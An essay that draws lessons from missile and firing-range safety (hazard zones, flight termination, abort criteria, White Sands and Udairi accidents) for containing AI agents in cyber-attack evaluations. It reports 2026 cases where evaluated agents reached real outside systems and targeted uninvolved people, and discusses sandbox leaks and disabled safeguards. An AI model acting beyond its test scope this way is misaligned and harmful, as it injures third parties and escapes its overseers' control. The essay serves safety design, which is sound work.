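# Range safety engineering as a model for testing hazardous AI capabilities

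## Test ranges and AI cyber evaluations

Range safety is the engineering and authority that keep the effects of a test within limits set before it starts. It developed around rockets, missiles and live ammunition. Engineers test these things because their behaviour is not yet known. A fault in a new missile's guidance, for example, may turn it towards a town. Because the people who run a test range cannot count on the missile working, they clear the area where it might fall, decide beforehand when they must stop the flight, and give someone the power to stop it.

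Companies and governments now test AI models in much the same state of ignorance. In an agentic cyber evaluation, an AI model uses tools over many steps to attack computer systems that the testers have set up for it. In 2026, agents in evaluations by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached real systems outside the tests. Some of their actions targeted people and organisations with no part in the testing. AISI's *Incident Report* on its own case concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Range engineers have long applied the same principle to rockets, though this comparison is an inference that AISI does not make.

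### An imagined launch

A missile range is an area of land, sea and airspace where engineers launch rockets and missiles and track them in flight. A live-fire range is ground where soldiers and weapons testers use real ammunition. Both need a hazard zone, the area that a test's effects could reach, which operators close or control during the test. US launch regulations apply the idea to any region of land, sea or air that the operator must survey, publicise, control or evacuate to keep the public safe (eCFR, *Organization and Definitions*).

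Suppose a team fires a small guided rocket eastward from a coast, and it is expected to land 60 kilometres out to sea. (All the numbers here are invented.) The range has closed a corridor of water 100 kilometres long and 30 kilometres wide, warned ships and aircraft to keep out, and confirmed by radar that the corridor is clear. Fishing boats are working just beyond its southern edge.

A range safety officer in the control room watches the test for danger to others and may end it even if the rocket's makers object. The most useful thing on the officer's screen is a moving dot that marks the instantaneous impact point, where the rocket would land if its engine stopped at that moment. A rocket keeps coasting after it loses thrust, so the dot can be many kilometres ahead of the rocket itself. The simplest way to calculate the dot's position ignores the air. *Presentation of Missile Flight Information*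 (1977), the Range Commanders Council's survey of the displays at seven US ranges, also lists methods that allow for drag, wind, the sharpest turn the missile can make and the spread of its debris.

Twenty seconds into the flight the steering jams, and the dot starts moving south at one kilometre per second. Weeks ago the range set its abort criteria, which are conditions written before a test that require the officer to stop it if they are met. One of them is that the dot crosses a line on the map. The line has to lie inside the edge of the hazard zone to allow for reaction time and scattering wreckage. If the officer and the equipment need three seconds to react, the dot will travel another three kilometres. If the wreckage can then scatter by four kilometres, the line has to be at least seven kilometres inside the edge. When the dot crosses it, the officer sends the command, and the pieces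 fall in the empty corridor.

The command goes to the flight termination system, which is separate from the rocket's own controls and ends its powered flight on command or by preset rules. The separation matters here because the rocket's controls are the part that has failed, and a stop command sent through them might have no effect. NASA's *Range Flight Safety Requirements* (2018) likewise define the system as providing independent termination. They also cover systems that make the whole decision on board, without anyone on the ground. One reason to build such systems is speed. The Range Commanders Council noted in 1977 that some missiles turn too sharply for a person to keep up, so the officer's display may serve only to monitor an automatic system.

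Termination authority is the right to end a test without the consent of the people running it. NASA gives its safety officers the authority to hold a launch, abort it or terminate the flight. In the imagined case, the rocket's makers are about to lose an expensive vehicle and might well ask for ten more seconds to see whether the steering recovers. At one kilometre per second, the dot would leave the corridor and pass over the boats in that time. Putting the termination criteria in writing beforehand settles that argument before anyone is trying to save a failing rocket.

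Some danger remains even when everyone does their job. Range engineers express it as expected casualties, the average number of people who would be seriously injured or killed per test if the test were repeated many times. Suppose one launch in 50 fails badly, one bad failure in 10,000 drops debris on a boat despite precautions, and the boat carries three people, all of whom are seriously injured or killed. The expected casualties are 1/50 × 1/10,000 × 3, or six per million launches. A range can compare that figure with a limit before agreeing to the test.

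A shell cannot be called back once fired, so safety on a live-fire range depends on the size of the hazard zone and on stopping the next shot. Some rockets are too weak to reach the public whatever goes wrong, which US regulations call physical containment. This is the most comfortable case for a safety officer because it requires no judgement during the flight.

### How a cyber evaluation works

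A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, testers connect it to a program that carries out the commands in that text, feeds the results back and prompts the model to continue. The agent might list the machines on a network, try a password on one of them, read the error message and try something else, and it can continue for hours. Its tools are often the ones human attackers use. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists a command line and a software library for writing attacks as examples.

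The simplest kind of task is the capture-the-flag challenge, which testers adopted from human hacking competitions. As Ghanem (2025) described in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, testers hide a string of characters, the flag, on a server with a known weakness, and the agent has to exploit the weakness to read the flag. Grading is easy because a program only has to check whether the agent's answer matches, but an agent that did nine-tenths of the work scores the same as one that did nothing. Evaluators therefore add checkpoints or review the logs afterwards. They use automatic graders for this when there are hundreds or thousands of runs (a run is one attempt at an evaluation task by one agent or group of agents).

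Testers need to repeat runs because the same model can take a different route each time. For its recent results, AISI averaged five runs and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025. But repetition also makes rare dangerous behaviour more likely to occur during testing. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a tester who watches ten runs will almost certainly see nothing wrong. Over 2,000 runs, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Few missile programmes conduct enough flights to encounter their rarest failures this way.

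A cyber range is a more elaborate simulated computer network built for attack and defence exercises. Ghanem said that most capture-the-flag challenges consist of a handful of Linux machines that can all connect to one another. A real company's network has several operating systems, firewalls between departments, monitoring software, and much that is of no use to an intruder. An agent on a good cyber range has to explore, give up on dead ends, and use what it learns in one part of the network in another. Success can also mean more than finding a string, such as extracting data or changing how a piece of equipment behaves.

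These evaluations take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. AISI builds its cyber ranges from virtual machines, whole computers simulated in software. According to Ghanem, this gives the institute close control over the network and lets it run software with unrepaired flaws fairly safely. A perfectly sealed sandbox would be equivalent to physical containment, because nothing the agent did could reach anyone outside it.

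A sandbox is no longer sealed once it has outbound access, meaning any route, direct or through another service, by which an agent can reach systems outside it. An agent with no internet connection of its own still has outbound access if it can use a server that fetches software from the internet. In October 2026, US agencies led by CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the National Security Agency issued guidance on hardening the sandboxes that developers use for model tests. The guidance is voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

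Testers also set a scope, the targets and actions that the evaluation permits. Unlike the sandbox, which is a barrier, the scope does not restrict an agent unless something enforces it. If the testers have allowed internet access, an agent can go far outside the scope by attacking a stranger's website, without breaking out of the sandbox.

### Why evaluators remove safeguards

AI companies release their models with filters that block harmful cyber activity. Evaluators often switch these safeguards off for capability tests, because a low score with them on might mean either that the model lacks the skill to attack or only that the filters blocked the attack. In the second case, anyone who later bypassed the filters could use that skill. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing at three points: before any safety measures, to find the model's maximum capability; after the developer adds safeguards,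 to see how much they reduce it; and again as close to release as possible.

Developers set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protection, so a test that underestimates a model could lead a company to release it with too little protection. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out, without human help, a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

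Evaluators have sometimes allowed internet access for the same reason. AISI wanted conditions that reflected what a capable human attacker could do, and such a person can look things up and download tools. An agent without internet access may fail because it lacks a program that a real attacker would have quickly downloaded.

This argument seems weaker than the one for removing the filters. Testers cannot measure unfiltered skill with the filters on, but they can load a sandbox with tools in advance or open it to a short list of approved sites. This limits the test, since nobody can list beforehand everything a resourceful attacker might look for, but it provides a boundary that holds however the agent behaves. The boundary matters more in an evaluation than in ordinary use because the agent has attack tools, an instruction to attack and no filter.

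### The hardest range so far

The agents in these tests are now very capable. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, reports the results of two OpenAI models on the institute's most difficult cyber range. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path for the models to find, but the builders did not deliberately include one in Zero Energy.

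Each agent started with a machine that had attack tools and a connection to the network, but no account on the company's systems. It was told only to take administrative control of the research department's Windows computers. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the "Critical" threshold.

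No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer. The people best placed to predict the agents' abilities had underestimated them, which is an argument for setting a test's limits without relying on such predictions.

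*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the result's limits, drawing on the technical report. The safeguards were off. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. The network was small, had no real users, and did not rely on the cloud services that most organisations use.

The simulated network was also misconfigured, which let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The runs are therefore better evidence about an intruder who can already reach the inside of a network than about one starting from outside. The mistake matters for the safety of testing too, because it remained after five months of work and an outside review of the design, in a network built to be hard to attack. Inside the range, it could only make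 the task easier. Engineers configure the outer boundary of a sandbox in much the same way, and a similar mistake there could give an agent a route to other people's computers.

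## White Sands, 1947: who may stop a rocket

The US Army opened White Sands Proving Ground in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 and used it to fire captured German V-2s, the 14-metre ballistic missiles that had hit London and Antwerp. About 127 German rocket specialists came to the United States to help. According to *Operation Paperclip at Fort Bliss* (Enscore, 1998), their contracts covered both firing the V-2s and developing a new missile, Hermes II.

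A V-2 could not correct its own course. A timer made it climb vertically for a few seconds and then tilt to a chosen angle, which it held until the engine stopped. If the steering failed, the rocket could easily leave the range, so engineers added a radio receiver that let someone on the ground cut off the fuel. White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020) records three uses of this cutoff in 1946. In April, the first V-2 to fly from the range became erratic, and an operator cut its fuel after 19 seconds. In August, another rocket turned west almost at once, and an operator cut its fuel within seconds. In November, the operators waited until a gyrating rocket had passed over the range's living quarters before cutting its fuel, and it came down inside the boundary.

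### Two accidents in a fortnight

On 15 May 1947, a V-2 carrying instruments for the Naval Research Laboratory had trouble steering from lift-off. It climbed to about 120 kilometres, tumbled and broke up, and pieces fell in and around Alamogordo, a town of 5,000 people about 55 kilometres from the launch site. Time magazine reported that one woman phoned the Army and told it to remove the debris from her back yard. A V-2 needed most of its minute or so of fuel to climb that high, so the engine probably ran for its full time despite the steering trouble.

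The second rocket took off at about 7:30 pm on 29 May. It should have flown north but went south, passed over El Paso, Texas, and crashed five to six kilometres south of the business district of Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. It left a crater 15 metres wide and 7 metres deep. The impact shook buildings in both cities, and there was a store of mining explosives nearby, but nobody was hurt.

*The Hermes Program* (Court, 2020) identifies this rocket as Missile 0, the first Hermes II. It was a modified V-2, meant eventually to carry a cruise missile as its second stage. Hermes was classified, and Court, who directs the range's museum, attributes many of the contradictions in the records to the Army's efforts to hide the program while explaining its very visible launches to the public.

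### Why the engine kept burning

Lieutenant Colonel Harold Turner, the range's commanding officer, gave the earliest explanation. He said that a gyroscope had failed and that the safety control department had made an "error in judgment" by not shutting off the engine as soon as it knew the rocket was off course. The *El Paso Times* printed his explanation the next morning, and Alamogordo Town News' *Alamogordo, White Sands and The Missiles that Blew Up in Alamogordo* reproduces the article.

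In an interview 24 years later, Ernst Steinhoff, one of the German engineers, said the controls failed after 15 or 20 seconds, when the rocket was already supersonic. He said he let the fuel burn because that would save a city block, though not a house (Steinhoff (1971)). He presumably meant that a rocket with full tanks would do more damage where it landed. Steinhoff and Turner agree that someone chose to leave the engine on, but disagree about whether that was a mistake.

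Ignoring air resistance and the rocket's height, a rocket that loses thrust at speed *v* can coast at most *v*²/*g* across level ground, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second, that is 12 kilometres. El Paso is roughly 70 kilometres south of the launch site, so cutting the engine when the controls failed should have dropped the rocket in the desert. The rocket needed about 800 metres per second to reach the city, and a V-2 took more than 20 seconds to reach that speed. Steinhoff's reason makes sense only after that point. Before then there was time to act, which supports Turner's complaint.

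The museum suggests instead that the rocket changed course near the end of its burn, because the radio cutoff had little or no effect. If so, someone did send the command, but too late to matter. Steinhoff, however, puts the failure much earlier, and Court says the rocket headed south immediately.

In the best-known version, a project scientist physically restrained the safety officer, apparently to avoid wasting the propellant. White Eagle Aerospace made this claim in a post marking the accident's 64th anniversary, and This Day in Aviation repeats it, but neither gives a source. Steinhoff told a story about another flight, in which a rocket came straight towards his safety observation post. A Navy enlisted man at the controls wanted to shut the engine off, but Steinhoff told him to keep his hands off, because he could see that the rocket was spinning and thought he knew what it would do.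 It passed about 45 metres away and landed harmlessly at the end of an airfield. The two stories may have merged over the years, though this is a guess.

Turner's version is the documented one. He had a secret programme to protect and a foreign government to placate, so there is reason to doubt his account. But he had already blamed the gyroscope, and adding that his own staff had misjudged the flight did not help hide Hermes II.

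The arrangement was bad even if nobody physically restrained anyone. Steinhoff, who belonged to a group under contract to develop that type of missile, says he made a safety decision about the rocket. He never said he wanted to save the test, and his concern for the city block may have been entirely sincere. But nobody can now tell whether his stake in the missile affected his judgement, and he might not have known himself.

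One recollection suggests that the experiment also took priority over radar tracking. In a 2019 comment on the White Eagle post, David Barton said he had tracked the flight from a radar station five kilometres south of the launcher. He remembered the rocket as an ordinary V-2 with research equipment, which contradicts Court. He also remembered that his radar was off to avoid interfering with that equipment, so he and three other soldiers had to follow the rocket optically.

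### Karsch's limit lines

The Army suspended firings until the Chief of Ordnance was satisfied that it could control future missiles, and launches resumed in July. Herbert Karsch, who became flight safety officer, had to work out how to control the missiles and keep them inside an area 145 kilometres long and 56 wide.

Karsch worried less about the wildest rockets than about those on nearly the right course, which could appear to be flying normally and still come down far outside the range. At least six rockets had circled back, one of them missing the control blockhouse by about 180 metres, but anyone watching could see that they had failed.

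His first system used two observers with telescopes, whose lines of sight crossed at right angles. An observer due south of the pad can see a rocket lean east or west but can hardly tell whether it is leaning north or south, so each observer watched for one kind of drift. In front of each telescope stood a "sky screen" marked with curved lines. A rocket that crossed a line on either screen was likely to fly out of bounds.

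Karsch could then send a radio signal that cut off the fuel, which was usually enough. For worse cases, he had a second signal that blew off the rocket's nose. While looking for ways to recover their instruments, engineers at White Sands had already found that a V-2 without its nose is no longer streamlined and falls much more slowly. It would probably land nearby instead of coasting on.

*Time* does not explain why the lines were curved, but it was probably because the same lean becomes more serious as the rocket speeds up. If so, the screens contained a rough forecast of where the rocket would land, calculated beforehand for an engine with normal thrust. This made the observer's task easy, because he only had to say whether the rocket had crossed a line. But the forecast would be wrong for an unusually fast or slow rocket.

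Karsch's next device, the Impact Predictor, removed that weakness. Two observers still tracked the rocket by telescope, but their instruments sent its direction from each station straight to an analogue computer. The computer calculated the rocket's position from the two directions and the stations' known locations, and its speed and heading from successive positions. It used these to continuously predict where the rocket would hit. If it predicted an impact in Albuquerque, Karsch could cut the fuel.

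White Sands kept improving the cutoff. A later chapter of the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *The V-2 Program* describes the cutoff on the Hermes A-3B, a 1954 missile. On command, a small guillotine ended the thrust by cutting the control line to a valve, and also cut the power to the motors that moved the fins. The missile could then no longer accelerate or hold itself steady. In August 1954, the range used the device to bring down a missile that had climbed less than three kilometres.

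### Where a rocket is and where it will land

Waiting to stop a rocket until it crossed the edge of the range would not work, because its engine could already have burned out by then. On 24 October 1946, a V-2 launched from White Sands finished its burn after 59.8 seconds, at a height of 27.4 kilometres and a speed of 1,216 metres per second. It then coasted up to about 105 kilometres and landed roughly 27 kilometres from its launch point.

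If we ignore the air and the curve of the Earth, we can calculate the landing point of a coasting rocket from its height *h*, its upward speed *w* and its sideways speed *u*. The time it takes to reach the ground is

*t* = (*w* + √(*w*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

and in that time it travels a distance of *u* × *t* sideways.

Two rockets above the same spot on the ground would appear at the same point on a map of present positions, even if they were going to land far apart. At the height and speed of the October flight, a rocket climbing at 5 degrees from the vertical would have a sideways speed of 106 metres per second and land about 28 kilometres away, much as the real one did. A rocket climbing at 20 degrees would have a sideways speed of 416 metres per second and land about 106 kilometres away, easily far enough to reach Juárez from the launch site.

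If the edge of the range is 20 kilometres from that point, the second rocket will cross it about 48 seconds after its engine stops, when there is no fuel left to cut off. Its predicted landing point, however, crosses the edge while the engine is still burning, because the thrust moves it there. Prediction also prevents some needless stops, such as when a rocket close to the edge is heading back towards the middle of the range.

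### The authority moves to Cape Canaveral

White Sands was too small for the missiles that the Army wanted next. In May 1947, the month of both accidents, the Army's requirements already included a missile with a range of at least 2,800 kilometres. Norris Gray, one of the first safety men at Cape Canaveral in Florida, said in a NASA interview that the military looked for a range over water because of the Juárez accident (Gray (2001), in *Bumper 8*). He was not at White Sands then and heard this second-hand, and the longer-range missiles would surely have forced a move anyway. In May 1949 Congress passed Public Law 60, which authorised the Air Force to establish a joint long-range proving ground for guided missiles. Cape Canaveral became its launch site.

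The first safety equipment there was improvised. Gray was fire chief and emergency services officer, and also helped with the fuelling. He visited White Sands to learn how its crews destroyed stray rockets, and found that they fixed a strip of explosive along the oxygen tank to split it open. There was too little explosive for tests, so, as Gray recalled, you really had to hope that it worked.

The Air Force took responsibility for range safety at Cape Canaveral with the first launch in 1950 and kept it when NASA began launching there. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, describes how the two organisations formalised this in the Webb-McNamara Agreement of 17 January 1963, named after NASA's administrator and the defence secretary. The agreement confirmed that the Air Force could require flight termination systems on NASA's vehicles as well as military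 ones, and that its authority ran from lift-off until the vehicle reached orbit. A further agreement in June gave NASA responsibility for ground safety inside its own space centre but left flight safety with the Air Force, so an Air Force officer could destroy a rocket whose success was NASA's responsibility.

By this time the safety officer's display showed the instantaneous impact point alongside the rocket's position. Lines on either side of the planned path marked how far the landing point could stray before it endangered people or property. While it stayed between them, the officer did nothing. (US launch rules still rely on limits of this kind.)

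If the landing point crossed a line, or the rocket failed in some other way, the officer sent two commands. The first shut down the engines, which stopped the landing point from moving any further, and armed small explosive charges. After a built-in delay, the second set off the charges, which ruptured the propellant tanks so that the propellants mixed and burned before the wreckage reached the ground. Each powered stage carried two receivers for these commands.

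NASA also had to decide who could call for an abort in the first ten seconds, when a drifting rocket might hit its launch tower. Officials at the space centre wanted the launch director to have that power. The astronauts objected that he might use it at a bad moment for them, and they won. The director could switch on a warning light in the spacecraft, but the crew decided whether to fire the escape rocket. That seems reasonable when the people deciding are the ones most at risk. Residents of a town under the flight path can't stop the rocket themselves, so someone else has to be able to do it for them.

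### The case against an outside stop

These arrangements led to the principle that the person who can stop a test should not be responsible for its success. A programme manager who stops a flight needlessly loses a rocket and months of time, while a stop that comes too late harms other people. An AI company would recreate the White Sands arrangement of early 1947 if it let the team that needs an evaluation's results decide whether to end a dangerous run.

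One objection is that a safety officer who loses nothing when a rocket is destroyed will destroy too many of them. Equipment for stopping a rocket can also go off by accident. In June 1951 a V-2 at White Sands had risen about 15 centimetres when a short circuit set off the charges meant to break it up during its descent. The rocket fell back and exploded.

From March 1962, the NASA centre in Houston that managed the Apollo spacecraft resisted an Air Force demand for a destruct system on board, because a stray signal might trigger it or it might explode during docking. The system was also heavy, and a 120-pound version would have required about 1,700 pounds of extra thrust or a lighter first stage. The Air Force replied that a spacecraft could fall back onto the Cape, and that its manual required a way to shut down and destroy every stage. Adolf Knothe, the range safety chief on NASA's side,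 studied the probabilities and saw "no absolutely objective answer to this dilemma".

Taking the cutoff decision away from a rocket's builders may also mean losing the best judgement available. When Steinhoff's rocket was spinning, he told a frightened man not to touch the cutoff, and he was right, because he understood the rocket better. Limit lines recover much of that knowledge, since the builders can help draw them before the flight. For Apollo, NASA supplied trajectories showing how far a normal rocket might stray because of wind or small differences in its engines. The resulting corridor was wide enough to contain 99.73% of normal flights, so an officer who destroyed every rocket that left it would wrongly destroy about one healthy rocket in 370.

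NASA could therefore see the rule's possible drawbacks, but it did not always know how the Air Force had arrived at its rules. Kurt Debus, who ran NASA's launch centre, complained that his staff felt uninformed about how the range calculated its destruct areas. Christopher Kraft of the Houston centre brought Air Force officers onto the committee working on the problem, and found that they were as anxious as NASA to avoid hampering the programme. In November 1963 the two sides agreed that the spacecraft would carry a destruct system after all. NASA kept arguing against the system, with its weight among the main arguments, and formally asked for a waiver in September 1964. General Leighton Davis, who commanded the Air Force's ranges, told the Cape to grant it.

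## Army firing ranges: danger zones and cease-fire

An operator at White Sands could shorten a V-2's flight by cutting its fuel, but nobody can stop or redirect a bullet once it is fired or an unguided bomb once it is dropped. An act is recallable if someone can still prevent its harm after it begins, and irreversible if nobody can. Firing a shot is irreversible, so a live-fire range has to control who may fire as well as who may enter the hazard zone.

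The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps' *Range Safety* (2025) sets the rules for training with live weapons, from pistols to guided missiles. Weapons testing is largely exempt, although the commands that run test ranges must write their own standards to protect life and property. The training rules give exact hazard zone dimensions for each type of ammunition, so anyone with a map and a protractor can draw the zone.

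### A danger zone for one rifle

The Army calls the hazard zone for a ground weapon a surface danger zone. The table gives the zone's main dimensions for three 5.56 mm bullets fired at sea level over earth. The M855A1 is the Army's standard rifle bullet, the M855 is its predecessor, and the M1037 is a short-range training bullet.

| Dimension | M855A1 | M855 | M1037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance X: the farthest the bullet can travel | 3,521 m | 2,958 m | 370 m |
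| Distance Y: the farthest point at which it may ricochet sideways | 3,100 m | 2,450 m | 345 m |
| Distance W: how far sideways a ricochet may go | 400 m | 215 m | 22 m |
| Angle P: how sharply the ricochet area opens | 60° | 34° | 16.9° |
| Angle Q: how sharply it closes | 15° | 15° | 13° |
| Height that ricochets may reach | 295 m | 158 m | 16 m |

Drawing the danger zone for the M855A1 starts with a line from the firing point through the target. The line has to be 3,521 metres long even if the target is only 300 metres away, because a bullet that misses may keep going.

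Some shots will also miss to one side. Two more lines, one 5 degrees to each side of the first, are joined at their far ends by an arc to form a wedge called the dispersion area. It is about 610 metres wide at the far end and allows for the way the soldier handles the rifle, wear in the barrel and the temperature of the propellant. The angle may be only 2 degrees for people shooting from fixed positions if the range authorities approve a risk assessment.

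Bullets that hit the ground can bounce out of the wedge, so the danger zone has a wider boundary on each side. This boundary leaves the firing point at 60 degrees outwards from the edge of the wedge until it is 400 metres from that edge, about 230 metres down the range. It then runs parallel to the edge. The Army expects no sideways ricochets beyond 3,100 metres, so the boundary has to rejoin the wedge there. Since it closes at 15 degrees, it must start to turn inwards at about 1,600 metres. The Army calls the whole shape a batwing. Drawn this way, it is nearly 1,100 metres across at its widest and covers about 2.9 square kilometres.

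Where shooters stay in one place, a range may use a simpler cone-shaped danger zone. The cone contains fewer of the ricochets than the batwing but, unlike the batwing, has a 100-metre buffer along each side. Exploding ammunition needs another buffer at the far end to contain fragments.

The zone also has a ceiling, because a ricochet may rise 295 metres and hit a low-flying aircraft. That figure covers only ricochets, and a bullet fired at the steep upward angle that gives it the greatest range would rise higher.

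These dimensions change with altitude and wind. Bullets travel farther in thin air, so at 7,000 feet (about 2,100 metres) the M855A1's maximum distance increases to 4,369 metres. Each metre per second of tailwind adds another 29 metres, and each metre per second of crosswind widens the wedge by 0.4 degrees on the side it blows towards. A crosswind of 10 metres per second would therefore widen a 5-degree angle to 9 degrees on that side.

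Changing the ammunition can affect the danger zone more than the weather does. When the Army replaced the M855 with the M855A1, the danger zone for the same rifle became 563 metres longer and the ricochet area nearly twice as wide. If a range had kept using its old map, people could have been standing where the new bullet might hit them. The M1037 travels only about a tenth as far, so soldiers can practise on much less land without safety depending more on their aim.

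### One in a million

The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps aim for a probability of no more than one in a million that a munition or hazardous fragment will leave the danger zone. They set the same goal for weapons dropped or fired from aircraft. This presumably means one in a million per round, though the rule does not specify that. If so, a range that fired a million rounds a year at exactly the limit would average one escape a year, with about a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. The probability of an escape differs from expected casualties because a munition or fragment that leaves the zone may not hit anyone.

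The figure also assumes that people follow the procedures. According to the regulation, danger zones "should not account for human error". The wedge allows for an unsteady hand, but not for a soldier who turns round with a loaded rifle. A zone that covered every direction would be a circle of radius 3,521 metres, with an area of about 39 square kilometres, more than 13 times that of the batwing. Few ranges could spare that much land for one rifle. Ranges instead mark the left and right limits of fire and rely on supervisors to keep the rifles pointing between them.

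Commanders can also approve a smaller zone, for up to a year at a time, where a hill or wall would stop the bullets. Any accident suspends the approval until investigators have finished and the commander approves the smaller zone again. On some ranges, planners may end the zone at Distance Y instead of Distance X, but the rules forbid them to do this to make the bullets appear to stay inside the installation's boundary, even though redrawing the zone costs much less than buying land.

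### Three to start, one to stop

An officer in charge runs the firing and is responsible for it. Under the Army's rules, this officer may not take part in the training or do any other job during it. A range safety officer, who usually has no other duties either, checks that the unit is in the right place and has the approved ammunition, and that the weapons' positions and settings are within limits. The safety officer also confirms that no unauthorised people are in the danger zone.

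The installation's range operations desk must then give the unit "hot" status, which is permission to fire. Before the first shot, the safety officer reviews the completed checks with the officer in charge and confirms that the unit has "hot" status.

This range safety officer is less independent than the one at Cape Canaveral. The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps describe the position as the direct representative of the officer in charge, to whom the safety officer also reports. Most of the independent oversight comes from the range operations desk, which belongs to the installation and can withdraw the unit's permission.

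Firing can't start until the officer in charge, the safety officer and the desk staff all agree, but anyone who sees an unsafe condition can order a cease-fire. A mistaken cease-fire on a rifle range delays firing by a few minutes. Giving everyone that power on a missile range would be reckless, because a nervous observer could destroy a healthy rocket. The less harm a mistaken stop does, the more people can safely have the power to order one. For large exercises, commanders must also appoint safety monitors who take no part in the action. The monitors keep the moving troops in sight and should have a way to signal a cease-fire.

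A cease-fire ends the weapon's hot status. Under the regulation's definitions, firing can resume only when the range operations desk gives permission again. If a round has left its danger zone, local firing of that weapon with that ammunition must stop until someone has found the cause. If the unit did everything right and the ammunition worked properly, the commander must report the incident to the people who manage the weapon, presumably because the official zone may be too small.

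### Udairi Range, 12 March 2001

None of this protects people who have to work inside the zone. According to the Pentagon's first notice, *DoD Investigates F/A-18 Training Accident* (2001), a Navy F/A-18 dropped three 500-pound unguided bombs near Observation Post 10 at Udairi Range in Kuwait. Controllers at the post had called in the strike as part of an exercise in close air support, in which aircraft attack targets near friendly troops. The bombs killed five Americans and a New Zealander and injured 11 other people.

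US Central Command, which was responsible for American forces in the region, investigated and found that the pilot had mistaken the observation post for his target, according to the official summary, *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range* (Rhem, 2001). The procedure should have caught the mistake, because the pilot had to radio "Target in sight; friendlies in sight" and then wait for a controller on the ground to answer "cleared hot". He apparently never made the call, and he released the bombs before he was cleared.

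During the attack, an airborne controller in a second Navy aircraft told the pilot "good nose position", which was not a standard call for that type of mission. The investigators concluded that the call gave the ground controller false confidence that the attack was going well, and may have done the same to the pilot.

The pilot had also asked for someone to illuminate the target. The ground controller apparently turned towards the man with the infrared pointer, so he took longer to notice that the aircraft was lining up on the post. When he noticed, he immediately called "Abort, abort", but the bombs were already falling and exploded seconds later. The ground controller was among the seriously injured.

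News reports differ on who cleared the attack. The day after the accident, PBS (2001) mentioned reports that a controller had mistakenly cleared it, but officials would not confirm them. Gjelten (2001), in *Bombing Accident*, reported that the ground controller had tried to call off the attack but the go-ahead had mistakenly come from a second Navy aircraft. Al Bawaba's *Pilot Error Blamed for Bombing in Kuwait* (2001), which drew on the New York Times, said two controllers had authorised the release.

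Rhem's account deserves the most weight because it summarises the finished investigation. It may also explain some of the others. The "go-ahead" from the second aircraft could have been the remark about nose position, and a pilot who released his bombs before he was cleared might have received clearance afterwards.

The timing of the abort call is less disputed. Two days after the accident, Al Bawaba's *Pentagon Says Abort Call Came too Late to Stop Kuwait Bombing* (2001) reported a Pentagon spokesman's statement that the call had come seconds too late.

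### What the aircraft could reach

The observation post was safe only as long as the pilot attacked the right place. An aircraft that can fly over the whole range can bomb anything on it, so a zone drawn around the intended target is a poor guide to where a mistaken attack will land. Supervisors can see where a rifle is pointing and correct it, but a pilot chooses his own aim, often out of their sight. An AI agent also chooses its own targets, so its hazard zone would have to include every system it can reach, whatever target it was assigned.

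The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps allow controllers inside the danger zone because they sometimes have to work within reach of the bombs, so controllers need some other protection. At Udairi, nobody had required people on the range to wear body armour or helmets. The investigators thought these might have protected some of the casualties and recommended both for future use. General Tommy Franks, who led Central Command, gave commanders in the region 45 days to find ways to make the range safer.

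### Checks before release

If a distracted controller says nothing, a pilot who must wait for clearance won't drop the bombs, but a pilot who may attack unless told to abort can. The procedure at Udairi required clearance, but once the pilot had gone ahead without it, everyone at the post depended on the abort call. The controller would have had to recognise the mistake, speak and be understood before the pilot pressed the release.

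The radio procedure had no physical connection to the bombs, so the pilot could release them without permission. A mechanical lock that opened only on clearance would have stopped him. Software can similarly block an AI agent's action before it runs. In the New York Times version, however, the controllers themselves approved the attack on the wrong place, so a lock would not have helped. Preventing that mistake requires a second person to check the target without relying on the controllers' judgment.

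The current regulation calls a stronger version of this the triple check, in which at least three independent checks confirm the target before release. Keeping the checks independent is difficult. Three people at Udairi might have caught the error, but the airborne controller's casual remark reassured the ground controller and perhaps the pilot. When three people rely on one another's confidence, they may provide little more protection than one person would.

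Checks before release also take time, and too many would make training slow and unrealistic. Once the desk has declared a range hot, soldiers can fire hundreds of rifle rounds without a new clearance for each shot, and all of the rounds should land in the same zone. For air attacks in live-fire exercises, the rules require those involved to identify both the target and the positions of friendly troops before anyone fires or drops a weapon. The difference makes sense if each attack involves a new choice of target, because permission for one attack doesn't establish where the next bomb will go.

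## United States launch rules: risk limits and abort lines

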